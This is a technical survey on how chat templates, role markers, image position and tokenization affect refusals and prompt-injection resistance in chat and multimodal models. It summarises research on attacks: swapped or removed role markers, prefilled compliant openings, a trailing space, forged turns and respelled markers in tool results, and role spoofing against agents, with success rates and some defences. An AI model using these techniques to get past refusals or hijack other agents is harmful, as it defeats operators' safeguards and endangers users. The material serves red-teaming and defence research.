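# Robustness of multimodal models to non-standard prompt templates and input structure

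## How a multimodal prompt is built and where safety training enters

A multimodal chat model accepts images along with text and replies in text. Before a conversation reaches the model, software arranges it in a fixed format, with markers that show who is speaking and where the image belongs. Developers train the model on inputs in that format, and they usually use the same format when they teach it to refuse harmful requests. Refusals can therefore depend on the format as well as the request.

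In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this dependence can be. They gave 520 harmful requests, without images, to Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model that Microsoft released in August 2024. With the standard layout, 6.35% of the replies were something other than a stock refusal. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant markers without changing the requests, that figure rose to 65.96%. A second model checked the replies for harmful content and flagged 5.77% before the swap and 61.35% after.

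Phi-3.5-vision is an old model, but its template, its sample code and these test results are all public, so a reader can follow one of its prompts from end to end.

### From the user's message to the reply

A chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to *Chat templates*, in Hugging Face's documentation for the Transformers library, a chat remains a single token sequence however the application displays it. Developers reserve some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, for structure. A role marker is the token or tokens that identify the speaker as the user, the assistant (the model itself), a tool, or the system (the operator's standing instructions).

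Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a receipt and asks for the total. The application represents this as a message with a role, "user", and content. The template turns the message into a longer string. The user typed only the question, but according to Microsoft's model card, *Phi 3.5 vision instruct*, the string for Phi-3.5-vision consists of the user marker, a numbered image placeholder, the question, an end-of-turn marker and the assistant marker, with line breaks between most of them. The image placeholder is the special token that marks where the image will enter the sequence.

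Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the general form of a one-turn prompt as

x = b ⊕ r1 ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r2

where x is the whole input and ⊕ joins one token sequence to the next. They tested only text prompts, so their m contains only words. In a multimodal prompt it also contains the image placeholder.

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|
| b | token that opens a turn | none of its own: the role marker also opens the turn |
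| r1 | role marker of the first speaker | user marker |
| m | message | image placeholder, then the question |
| e | token that closes a turn | end-of-turn marker |
| r2 | role marker of the next speaker | assistant marker |

The formula has no e after r2 because the model has not yet written the assistant's turn. A setting in the Transformers library adds r2, the final marker. Without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to the documentation.

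Tokenization then converts the string into numbers. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Phi-3-mini, the family's small language model, has a vocabulary of 32,064 entries, including some that the developers added for the chat template. The image placeholder is entry 32044 in the code that vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, uses to run the Phi-3 vision models.

That single number cannot represent an image, so a component called a processor expands the placeholder into the pattern a given model requires, as Hugging Face's *Multimodal processors* describes. In the example code, the pattern is an opening token, an image token repeated according to the number of image crops, and a closing token. An image encoder converts the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), and a projector converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. This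 second conversion is necessary because the encoder in the vLLM code produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, while Phi-3-mini uses vectors of 3,072. The converted image vectors take the places that the placeholder reserved, and the language model then processes them as if they were text tokens, as *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) explains for models of this type.

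To generate a reply, the model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Microsoft's sample code removes the input and special tokens before it prints the reply, which is why users of a finished application never see the markers.

The image's position in the prompt depends on software that the model's developer may not control. In the Phi sample code, the programmer types the placeholders by hand at the start of the user's message. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, as printed in Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates*, instead goes through the parts of a message in order and writes an image marker wherever it reaches an image. If an application lists the text first, the text therefore comes first in the prompt. On the page that carries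 the Phi model card, one ready-made code sample lists the image before the question and another lists it after. Whether that difference survives into the token sequence depends on the template and the server. The processor documentation includes a check that compares the number of placeholders with the number of images but ignores their position.

### Why the order of image and text matters

Inside the model, each token has an internal state, a vector that the model updates layer by layer with information from other tokens. The mechanism for this exchange is attention. In chat models of this kind attention is causal, which means that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens and never on later ones. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) gives the standard expression for the attention weights:

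softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d)

Q and K are matrices computed from the token states, and their product scores how relevant each token is to every other token. The number d is the length of the vectors being compared. M is the causal mask, which adds zero to the scores of permitted pairs and minus infinity to those of pairs whose second token comes later. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero.

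When the image comes first, the model processes it without any information about the question, while the question's tokens can use the image. Putting the text first gives the image tokens access to the question, but *Seeing is Understanding* points out that this does not remove the problem, because the text then has no access to the image. The last token of the prompt can attend to everything in either order, so the reply always has access to both the image and the request, but the intermediate states it works from depend on the order.

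*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of visual question answering, measures the size of this effect. It compares the image tokens' states at layer 18 with the states the same image produces when shown alone, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The mean similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it, with a low of 0.62 in the second case. Placing the question both before and after the image produced exactly the same image states as placing it only before, because the image tokens cannot attend to the second copy.

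Question-first prompts nevertheless scored worse on the benchmark. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* attributes this to the long run of image tokens between the question and the answer. None of this involves harmful requests, so it is not evidence about refusals, but it shows that moving an image changes the model's computation even when every word and pixel stays the same.

### Instruction tuning and safety training

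After pre-training, a language model can continue text but has not been trained specifically for conversation. In instruction tuning, developers teach it to answer by formatting conversations with a chat template and training the model on the result. This stage gives the template's markers their function. Hugging Face cites Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that were tuned from the same base model but use different markers. Either model performs drastically worse when given the wrong markers.

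Safety training follows the same pattern with different examples. Microsoft used safety data in two stages of training Phi-3.5-vision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good replies. In direct preference optimization, it learns to favour a preferred reply over a rejected one to the same prompt. The data included text-only sets and in-house sets with images. Microsoft compared versions of the model with and without this training on three safety benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 10, where higher is safer. The score rose from 4.66 to 9.10 on VLGuard, from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM, and from 7.06 to 8.16 on an internal benchmark. The training clearly works on the inputs in those benchmarks, but the report describes no safety test that varies the layout.

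Developers repeat safety training as they find failures. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle, in which developers search for weaknesses and retrain the model over several rounds. The types of training data have changed little since. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) states that the model also trained on public safety datasets and on internal examples of requests it should refuse. In an automated evaluation, its defect rate was 1.4% for text inputs and 4.5% for image inputs.

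This training covers only one layout mostly for convenience. A developer who wants the model to work well applies its template to the whole dataset during preprocessing. Hugging Face recommends this because it keeps the template consistent with the training tokens. Legitimate applications will use the template too. Jiang and colleagues point out that this leaves a gap, because the model has to follow the format but a user with access to the raw input does not.

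The restriction to the assistant's replies has a similar origin. In safety data, the harmful request is in the user's turn and the refusal follows the assistant marker, so the model gets no examples of refusals in the user's turn. Shayegani and colleagues argue that this leaves the user role unaligned. They noticed the problem by accident when they had a model write both sides of synthetic conversations and the "user" became manipulative and deceptive toward the assistant.

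The evidence is mixed on their claim that Phi-3.5-vision was trained with the image placeholder in a fixed position, directly after the user marker. The model card recommends that position "given the nature of the training data". But the *Phi-3 Technical Report* describes an architecture that combines image and text tokens in "no particular order", and the pre-training data included documents with images scattered through the text. The report doesn't specify where images appeared in the safety data. Most likely, the model saw images in many positions during pre-training but learned its chat behaviour, including refusals, mostly with the image before the text. If so, it would be used to processing images elsewhere in the prompt but would have had little training in refusing requests laid out that way.

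### How researchers score refusals

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that count as answered under a stated scoring method. Jiang and colleagues define it as the number of harmful responses as a percentage of the number of queries. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero, so ASR has to be accompanied by the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Shayegani and colleagues measured the benign refusal rate on 520 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

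Whether a reply counts as answered depends on the scoring method. String matching scores the attack as successful when the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot assist". This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts any failed reply without a listed phrase as a harmful answer, including nonsense and off-topic text. A judge model, which is a separate model that reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful, can catch such cases. However, it also makes classification errors, and a verdict of "harmful" does not establish that the content is correct or usable.

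The two methods can give very different results when the layout is unusual. In one condition, Shayegani and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, another open vision-language model, with the roles exchanged and the image moved after the question. The ASR was 93.46% by string matching but 46.73% by their judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in the text-only model Vicuna after they removed all the template's special tokens, with an ASR of 90.6% by string matching and 40.4% by their judge. Unusual layouts seem to produce many replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers.

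String matching can also undercount successful attacks, because a reply can contain a refusal phrase and still supply the harmful content. When Jiang and colleagues placed a short opening of a compliant answer after the assistant marker, the attack success rate against Google's Gemini Pro was 70.2% by string matching and 83.5% by the judge.

### What counts as a structural change

A structural change is any change to the layout of the input that leaves the wording of the request the same. In the formula, it alters or drops b, r1, e or r2, or moves the image placeholder relative to the rest. Most published jailbreaks, meaning inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, leave the template intact and rewrite the request inside m, by wrapping it in a story or adding a computed string of characters. Attacks on the pixels are a separate group that changes the image vectors but not the layout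 or the words.

Shayegani and colleagues varied the position of the image placeholder and, separately, the image itself. Replacing a photograph of firearms with one of flowers gave nearly identical results throughout. In their tests, for requests whose text is already harmful, the image's position mattered but its subject hardly did. This finding does not extend to requests whose harmful part is in the picture.

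Attackers can combine all of these, and some cases are hard to classify. Jiang and colleagues placed opening words after the assistant marker, which leaves the request unchanged but adds text to the input. They treat this as an exploit of the template, since the added words work by occupying a field that the format reserves for the model.

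## Which structural changes can reach a deployed system

Testing a deployed system starts with listing who controls each part of its input. Someone with the model's weights can drop or rewrite any marker in the prompt, whereas a chat user cannot remove the markers that the provider's software adds but may be able to type imitations of them. An attack success rate measured with full access to the prompt therefore applies to a product only if an outsider can make the same change to the product's input.

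### Who controls each part of the input

Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights controls its entire input. They can write any template, and they can also choose the token IDs directly or skip tokens and feed the model vectors. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses both of these last two methods in a series of attacks on open-weight models. No server restricts the input, so the model's own training is the only protection.

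On a self-hosted server, the operator's settings determine how much a caller can change. vLLM has a start-up option that sets the chat template for all requests. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, another option lets callers replace the whole layout by sending a template with their request. By default, this option is off and the server uses the operator's template or the tokenizer's.

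A caller may also be able to bypass the template. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* includes examples of two kinds of request. A chat request contains a list of messages, which the server arranges with the template. A completion request contains the prompt as a single string, so the caller can type the markers in any order or leave them out. A tester should try completion requests even if the product never sends them, and should check the running server's settings because defaults can change between versions of vLLM.

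Moving the image may require less access. Red Hat lists a setting that controls whether the template receives a message as a plain string or as a list of parts. Given a list, a template like Llama 3.2 Vision's keeps the parts in order, so an ordinary chat request can put the image before or after the text.

In a hosted chat interface, the provider controls the template and the tokenizer, and the user supplies text and images. Jiang and colleagues could not run their template-mismatch tests on Gemini and Claude because the interfaces did not allow it, although Gemini's let them write the start of the assistant's reply. Some hosted services also reject messages containing the text of a reserved marker. Zhan and colleagues mention a setting in the tiktoken tokenizer library that does this.

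The remaining route is through material that the system reads for itself. An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a web search or an email reader, and acts on the results. An outsider who writes a web page or sends an email controls some of the text in those results. Putting instructions for the model in that text is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker usually wants an unauthorised action, such as a bank transfer. The instruction may look harmless in itself, but the model should refuse it because it did not come from the user.

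| Setting | What the outsider can write | What the operator fixes | Structural changes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | everything, including token numbers and vectors | nothing | all |
| Self-hosted server, completion requests open | the whole prompt as text | the tokenizer | missing, altered or swapped markers |
| Self-hosted server, chat requests only | role labels, message text and images | the template and tokenizer | forged markers inside a message, and often the order of image and text |
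| Hosted chat interface | message text and images, sometimes the start of a reply | the template, tokenizer and input checks | forged markers, unless the provider rejects them |
| Document or tool result | one block of text in the tool's turn | everything else | forged markers inside that block |

### Forged turns in a tool result

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markers strengthen an indirect prompt injection. Their baseline was an attention-grabbing opening followed by a malicious instruction, both in plain text. The forged version wrapped the opening in the target model's system markers and the instruction in its user markers. The wording of the instruction stayed the same, so the comparison isolates a structural change.

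The InjecAgent benchmark gives an agent a user task and a simulated tool result containing an injected instruction, then checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. The AgentDojo benchmark runs complete tasks over several turns and checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. Compared with the plain attack, forged markers raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The forged markers also interfered with the user's own task. Qwen3-235B completed 50.9% of user tasks on AgentDojo under the plain attack and 28.3% under the forged one.

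The averages combine models with very different results. On AgentDojo, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 0.3% to 51.4%, while xAI's Grok-2 went from 6.1% to 19.3%. On InjecAgent, Grok-2 barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Grok-2's template separates roles only lightly, which gives an attacker little to imitate.

An attacker on a hosted service may not know the model's template. Chang and colleagues attacked three closed models with templates borrowed from open-weight models, and a template from the same developer often worked. The gpt-oss template raised the AgentDojo ASR against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The wrong template could also weaken the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the plain injection in 8.2% of cases and the version with gpt-oss markers in 2.6%. A failed attack with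 one borrowed template is therefore poor evidence that a closed model is safe.

Simple filters that delete known markers from tool results offer limited protection. When Chang and colleagues altered 10% of the template's characters at random, the attack still outperformed the plain version on all three models they tested.

### One reserved token or several ordinary ones

*ChatInject* changes the text of a forged marker and how that text is tokenized together. The tokenizer can encode Qwen3's twelve-character start-of-turn marker either as the single reserved token that opens every genuine turn or as six ordinary word pieces. Both versions decode to identical text, so a request log looks the same in either case. The server's tokenizer determines which version the model receives.

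Zhan and colleagues placed six markers in user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, a common setup, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens. A caller restricted to ordinary chat requests could therefore still insert the tokens that mark a genuine turn boundary.

To measure how much the reserved token contributes, Zhan and colleagues held the text fixed and varied only the encoding. Their forged block closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. They compared three conditions:

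- **Reserved:** the forged markers keep their reserved tokens, as under default tokenization.
- **Split:** the tokenizer encodes the same marker characters as ordinary word pieces.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved tokens, but the tokenizer breaks ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into extra pieces until the prompt is as long as in Split.

The Matched condition is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual tokenization can change a model's behaviour by itself. Split and Matched have the same text and the same number of tokens, so the difference between them estimates the effect of the reserved tokens alone:

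Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

Zhan and colleagues tested this on InjecAgent, with 400 cases for each of its two attack types. The injected instruction is to call a harmful tool in direct-harm cases and to send the user's data to the attacker in data-stealing cases. They repeated each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The plain-labels column gives results for the same injection with role labels in ordinary words and no template markers.

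| Model | Attack | Plain labels | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
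| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |

Splitting the markers lowered the ASR by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. Almost none of this drop came from the extra tokens, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B, split markers worked less well than plain labels.

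Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of only 8.1 points on direct harm and no significant gap on data stealing. This model recognises the forged turn mostly from its text. Changing a single letter in each split marker to upper case lowered the ASR by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but by less than 10 on any other model. This recognition seems to depend on the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. With reasoning suppressed, the ASR fell from 75.3% to 35.8% for split markers but rose slightly for reserved ones, widening the gap to 49.8 points. Splitting may therefore give much more protection to a deployment that turns reasoning off to save money than to one that leaves it on.

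The Qwen3-8B gap also depended on the forged block. With two alternative blocks, it was −0.3 and 18.8 points, while the Llama-3.1-8B gap stayed between 54.6 and 61.5 points.

The gap also appeared on the more realistic AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B on the banking tasks, the gap was 12.4 points. This was much smaller than on InjecAgent, but the attack succeeded in only 22.5% of the banking cases even with reserved markers, and in 6.7% when the markers were split.

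### Where the effect comes from

A reserved token affects the model through its input vector. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with the vector of the nearest ordinary token, compared with 98.2% with the reserved vector. With the average of the vectors for the marker's word pieces, it succeeded 58.4% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, neither substitute matched the reserved vector's success rate. The vector of a different reserved token kept the success rate at or near its original level on both models. The effect therefore does not depend on a particular token ID, and an ordinary token can function as a turn boundary in at least one model.

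Instruction tuning probably creates much of this dependence. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning and measured how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Reserved markers strengthened this preference in all three tuned models but in none of the untuned ones. This is expected, because instruction tuning gives the markers their function.

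An earlier experiment seemed to show that reserved tokens hardly mattered. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets around the markers reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax rather than specific special tokens.

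Zhan and colleagues attribute the null result to the measure used. Deng and colleagues kept only cases where their attack already worked and a plain injection failed, and in such cases the probability on Qwen3-8B starts so close to 100% that it has almost no room to fall. When Zhan and colleagues measured the probability in a similar way on their own data, it fell by only 0.14 points on Qwen3-8B but by 40 on Llama-3.1-8B. But when they counted completed attacks, splitting into characters lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points.

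The reinterpretation is convincing, although it is not an exact replication, because Deng and colleagues used a template optimised by an automated search, while Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block. Both studies find that the text of the markers matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, but it was a mistake to treat that model as typical.

### Splitting markers as a defence

Operators can also use the Split condition as a defence, without retraining the model. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hugging Face tokenizers have an option, `split_special_tokens`, that encodes the text of special tokens as ordinary word pieces. However, it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and many models declare their tool markers as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. These tool markers include the ones that open and close a tool result, where the untrusted text arrives.

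Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the option left intact at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could insert. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were affected, but Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss were not. The option raises no error when it skips a marker, so an operator who tests it only on role markers will think it works.

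The uncovered markers are less dangerous than a forged system turn, but they still help an attacker. Zhan and colleagues used only tool markers to forge a block that closed the real tool result and opened a fake one. On the four models they tested, the block's success rate differed by 9.4 to 19.9 points between reserved and split markers. With reserved tokens, the block succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system turn.

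They propose tokenizing trusted and untrusted text separately. The server encodes the template as usual, but encodes user messages and tool results with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens. This also covers tool markers, provided the server tracks which text is untrusted. The defence changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. In a test on 57 harmless tasks, the agent completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, but the test could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more.

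Neither version of the defence stops the attack completely, because an attacker can replace the real markers with alternative spellings. Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 such spellings per model and tested the best one on fresh cases. It succeeded in 92.2% of cases against the defended Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.0% for the best attack on the undefended model. Across the four models, the defence lowered the best attack's success rate by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. On three of the models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector is close to that of the reserved token, the same substitution that restored the attack in the vector experiment. Six simple respellings chosen in advance did much worse, succeeding in 52.8% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting therefore stops a careless attacker on most models, but is much less effective against one who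 can search for spellings using a copy of the weights.

### Imitation markers against current models

Outsiders cannot directly send reserved tokens to closed models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether imitating those tokens is enough for role spoofing, in which an attacker makes text in a tool result look like a message from the user. They forged an entire exchange in which the model appears to finish its original task and the user then asks for something else. They state that the servers split any special tokens in the tool results.

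Some AgentDojo instructions are so clearly malicious that a model would refuse them no matter who gave them. To separate these refusals from the effect of role confusion, Edelman and colleagues measured how often each model carried out the same instruction when the real user gave it. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of requests from the real user and 47.8% from the forged user, a ratio of 96.2%. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the ratio ranged from 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 103.6% for Claude Opus 5, though the excess over 100% is within the margin of error. In a simpler test, where the attacker's tasks were similar in kind to the user's, the attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

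These figures apply to an attacker who can insert any characters into a tool result, but the result's format can prevent this. AgentDojo normally writes results as YAML, a text format that escapes some characters. With YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but failed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, where quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. A tester should therefore use the actual product's tool format.

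This seems to conflict with the large effect of splitting in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, but the two studies tested different attacks on different models. Zhan and colleagues measured a short fixed block, while Edelman and colleagues combined imitation markers with a plausible conversation. The Qwen3-8B results already showed that text alone can be enough. Together, the studies suggest that reserved tokens make a crude forgery much stronger, while a careful forgery may work without them.

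Edelman and colleagues explain the weakness as a failure of generalization. In principle, a model could identify the speaker by looking for the role word after the most recent real marker. But in ordinary training data, cruder rules give the same answer. A model can guess the role from the style of a message, or accept anything that resembles a marker. They construct a small two-layer network to illustrate this, in which the attention score of each position includes the term

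β(n + s_real + η s_fake)

Here n is 1 for a role word and 0 otherwise, and s_real and s_fake measure whether a real or an imitation marker comes just before it. The weight β sets how strongly a role word after a marker attracts attention. The parameter η sets how much imitations count, so the network ignores them at η = 0 and treats them as real at η = 1. If the training data contains no imitations, s_fake is always zero and η has no effect on the output, so training does not push η towards the safe value of 0.

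Training on one kind of attack did not protect against the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to identify the sender of a message, and held out some versions of each attack for testing. The model trained on messages with a misleading style identified the sender correctly in 100% of new cases of that kind, but in 0% of cases with imitations of Qwen's own markers. The results were reversed for the model trained on imitation markers. A developer who claims that a model resists prompt injection therefore needs to test it separately with imitation markers.

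Edelman and colleagues propose a defence that uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, to estimate for each token whether the model is treating it as tool output. The server can always identify which text came from a tool, so the system flags a tool result if the probe classifies part of it as something else. They trained the probes on fake conversations filled with random tokens, without any attacks. On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the probes detected over 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms on the test data. Asking the model who had sent the text worked equally well until the attacker added an instruction to lie about it. Gemma then detected almost nothing, but the probes still caught those attacks. Only whoever runs the model can use the probes, because they require access to internal states, and they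 do not detect injections that make no attempt to imitate another role.

### What changes when the input includes an image

All the measurements in this section come from text inputs, even where the model also accepts images. Deng and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. In a separate trial on commercial agents, they hid payloads in image metadata, but metadata is text stored in the image file, not part of the picture.

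A marker drawn in the picture would reach the model as image vectors without passing through the tokenizer, so it could not become a reserved token. Splitting special tokens would not affect it, and a filter that searches text for markers would miss it. A model might not treat the drawn marker as the start of a new turn, but imitation markers have succeeded against current models, so the possibility is worth testing on any system that reads screenshots or scanned documents.

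## Removing, replacing or overrunning the chat template

Forged markers add a false turn to a prompt but leave the real template in place. Anyone who controls the whole prompt can also change the real template. In 2024, researchers began to measure how such changes affect refusals in text-only chat models, and the tests on multimodal models built on their results. All the experiments in this section use only text. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are better evidence of how refusals fail than of how often current products fail.

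### Two ways to break the format

In *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues describe two kinds of attack on the template. A format mismatch changes or drops the tokens around the message:

x′ = b′ ⊕ r1′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r2′

The prime marks a token that may be missing or differ from the one in the model's own template. The message m stays the same. If the attacker drops all of these tokens, the prompt is just m.

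A message overflow keeps the template and adds text after it:

x′ = b ⊕ r1 ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r2 ⊕ s

Here s is the opening of a compliant answer, which the model tends to continue as it would continue a reply of its own.

Jiang and colleagues tested four open and four closed models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark. For the mismatch attacks, they removed all the markers or substituted another template, either Vicuna's, which labels the speakers in plain capitals, or ChatML, an OpenAI format with markers around every turn. The overflow attacks differed only in s, which was the same few words for every request, an opening that restated the request, or a set of openings that an uncensored model wrote for each request. Each cell in the table shows the ASR by string matching, then the ASR by a judge model, Llama-Guard-2.

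| Change to the prompt | Llama-3 | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 24.0% / 22.9% | 5.6% / 3.7% |
| All markers removed | 65.4% / 50.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 90.6% / 40.4% |
| Vicuna template | 1.2% / 1.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 10.8% / 4.6% | its own |
| ChatML template | 1.3% / 0.2% | 5.6% / 3.3% | 12.9% / 9.0% | 52.3% / 37.9% |
| Overflow, same words | 92.1% / 84.2% | 46.0% / 36.4% | 89.8% / 83.8% | 98.5% / 89.4% |
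| Overflow, restated request | 98.3% / 93.5% | 32.5% / 20.8% | 64.0% / 53.9% | 90.4% / 88.5% |
| Overflow, generated openings | 100.0% / 94.1% | 51.0% / 31.3% | 96.2% / 90.4% | 98.8% / 95.2% |

Removing the chat template markers raised the attack success rate (ASR) on all four open models, and the fixed overflow raised it further on each. The figures for generated openings may reflect more than one attempt per request, because the uncensored model writes five openings by default.

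In a smaller test on 50 requests, removing the markers made the opening tokens of a harmful reply 10¹⁰ times more probable. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so even a tenfold increase per token would produce that factor over ten tokens.

The tests on closed models depended on what each provider's interface allowed. Microsoft's Azure service let callers format the whole prompt for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI's own interface did not. Removing the markers through Azure raised the ASR from 9.6% to 86.5% by string matching and from 6.3% to 76.9% by the judge. Anthropic's interface let callers write the start of the reply. On Claude 3 Opus, the fixed overflow raised the ASR by the judge from 0.0% to 24.2%, and generated openings raised it to 48.1%.

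Changing the template can also strengthen jailbreaks placed in the user message. GPTFuzzer, which generates jailbreak prompts by mutating existing ones, had an attack success rate of only 9.0% on Llama-2, measured by string matching for refusal phrases. Removing the template's markers without GPTFuzzer gave 17.1%, and combining the two gave 99.2%. The judge rated 83.3% of the combined attacks successful, so most of them did more than produce odd replies that lacked a refusal phrase. Testing the jailbreak and the template change only separately would have missed most of the risk.

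### When a substitute template works

Llama-3 shows the sharpest contrast in the table. Its ASR by string matching was 1.1% under its own template and 1.3% under ChatML, but rose to 65.4% with no markers, so refusal carried over to another well-formed template but not to prompts without one.

This is more surprising because Llama-3's tokenizer has no reserved tokens for the ChatML markers. It splits them into ordinary word pieces, although the words "user" and "assistant" stay whole. Llama-3 refused just as reliably under Vicuna's template, which has no special markers. Its refusals seem to have depended on some recognisable sign that the user's turn had ended and the assistant's had begun, but not on the model's own reserved tokens.

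Reserved tokens mattered far more in the forged tool results than in the mismatch tests. Splitting them lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1 by over 50 points, probably because a forged turn appears alongside genuine markers in the same prompt, while the substitute template in a mismatch test is the only structure the model receives.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers between templates. Their results support this for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and Mistral refused more often under the substitutes than under its own template. But Vicuna's ASR under ChatML was 52.3%, and GPT-3.5's under the Vicuna template was 86.2%, no better than with no markers. Tokenization cannot explain the difference between Vicuna and Llama-2, because they share a vocabulary and split the ChatML markers in the same way. Their training is a more likely cause, since both started from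 the same base model. A low ASR under one substitute template is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about the same model with no template.

### A single extra space

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, showed that even a single space added to the end of the finished prompt, after the assistant marker, can have a similar effect. They discovered this through an error in another experiment. In the notation above, the change is an overflow in which s is one space, with no hint of a compliant answer.

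They tested eight families of open models on 100 AdvBench requests, using string matching.

| Model | ASR, normal template | ASR, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2, 7B and 13B | 0% | 0% |

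The effect was large in four families. Falcon already answered most of the requests without the space, and MPT's rise of six points could easily be chance with only 100 requests. Lin and colleagues read 80 of the replies and agreed with the automatic score for 74. Some punctuation marks also got past refusals, but they produced more gibberish.

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pre-training. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space rarely appears as its own token. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. With the space added, many of the models began their replies with numbers, which none had done without it. The researchers suggest that the space leads a model to start a numbered list instead of a refusal.

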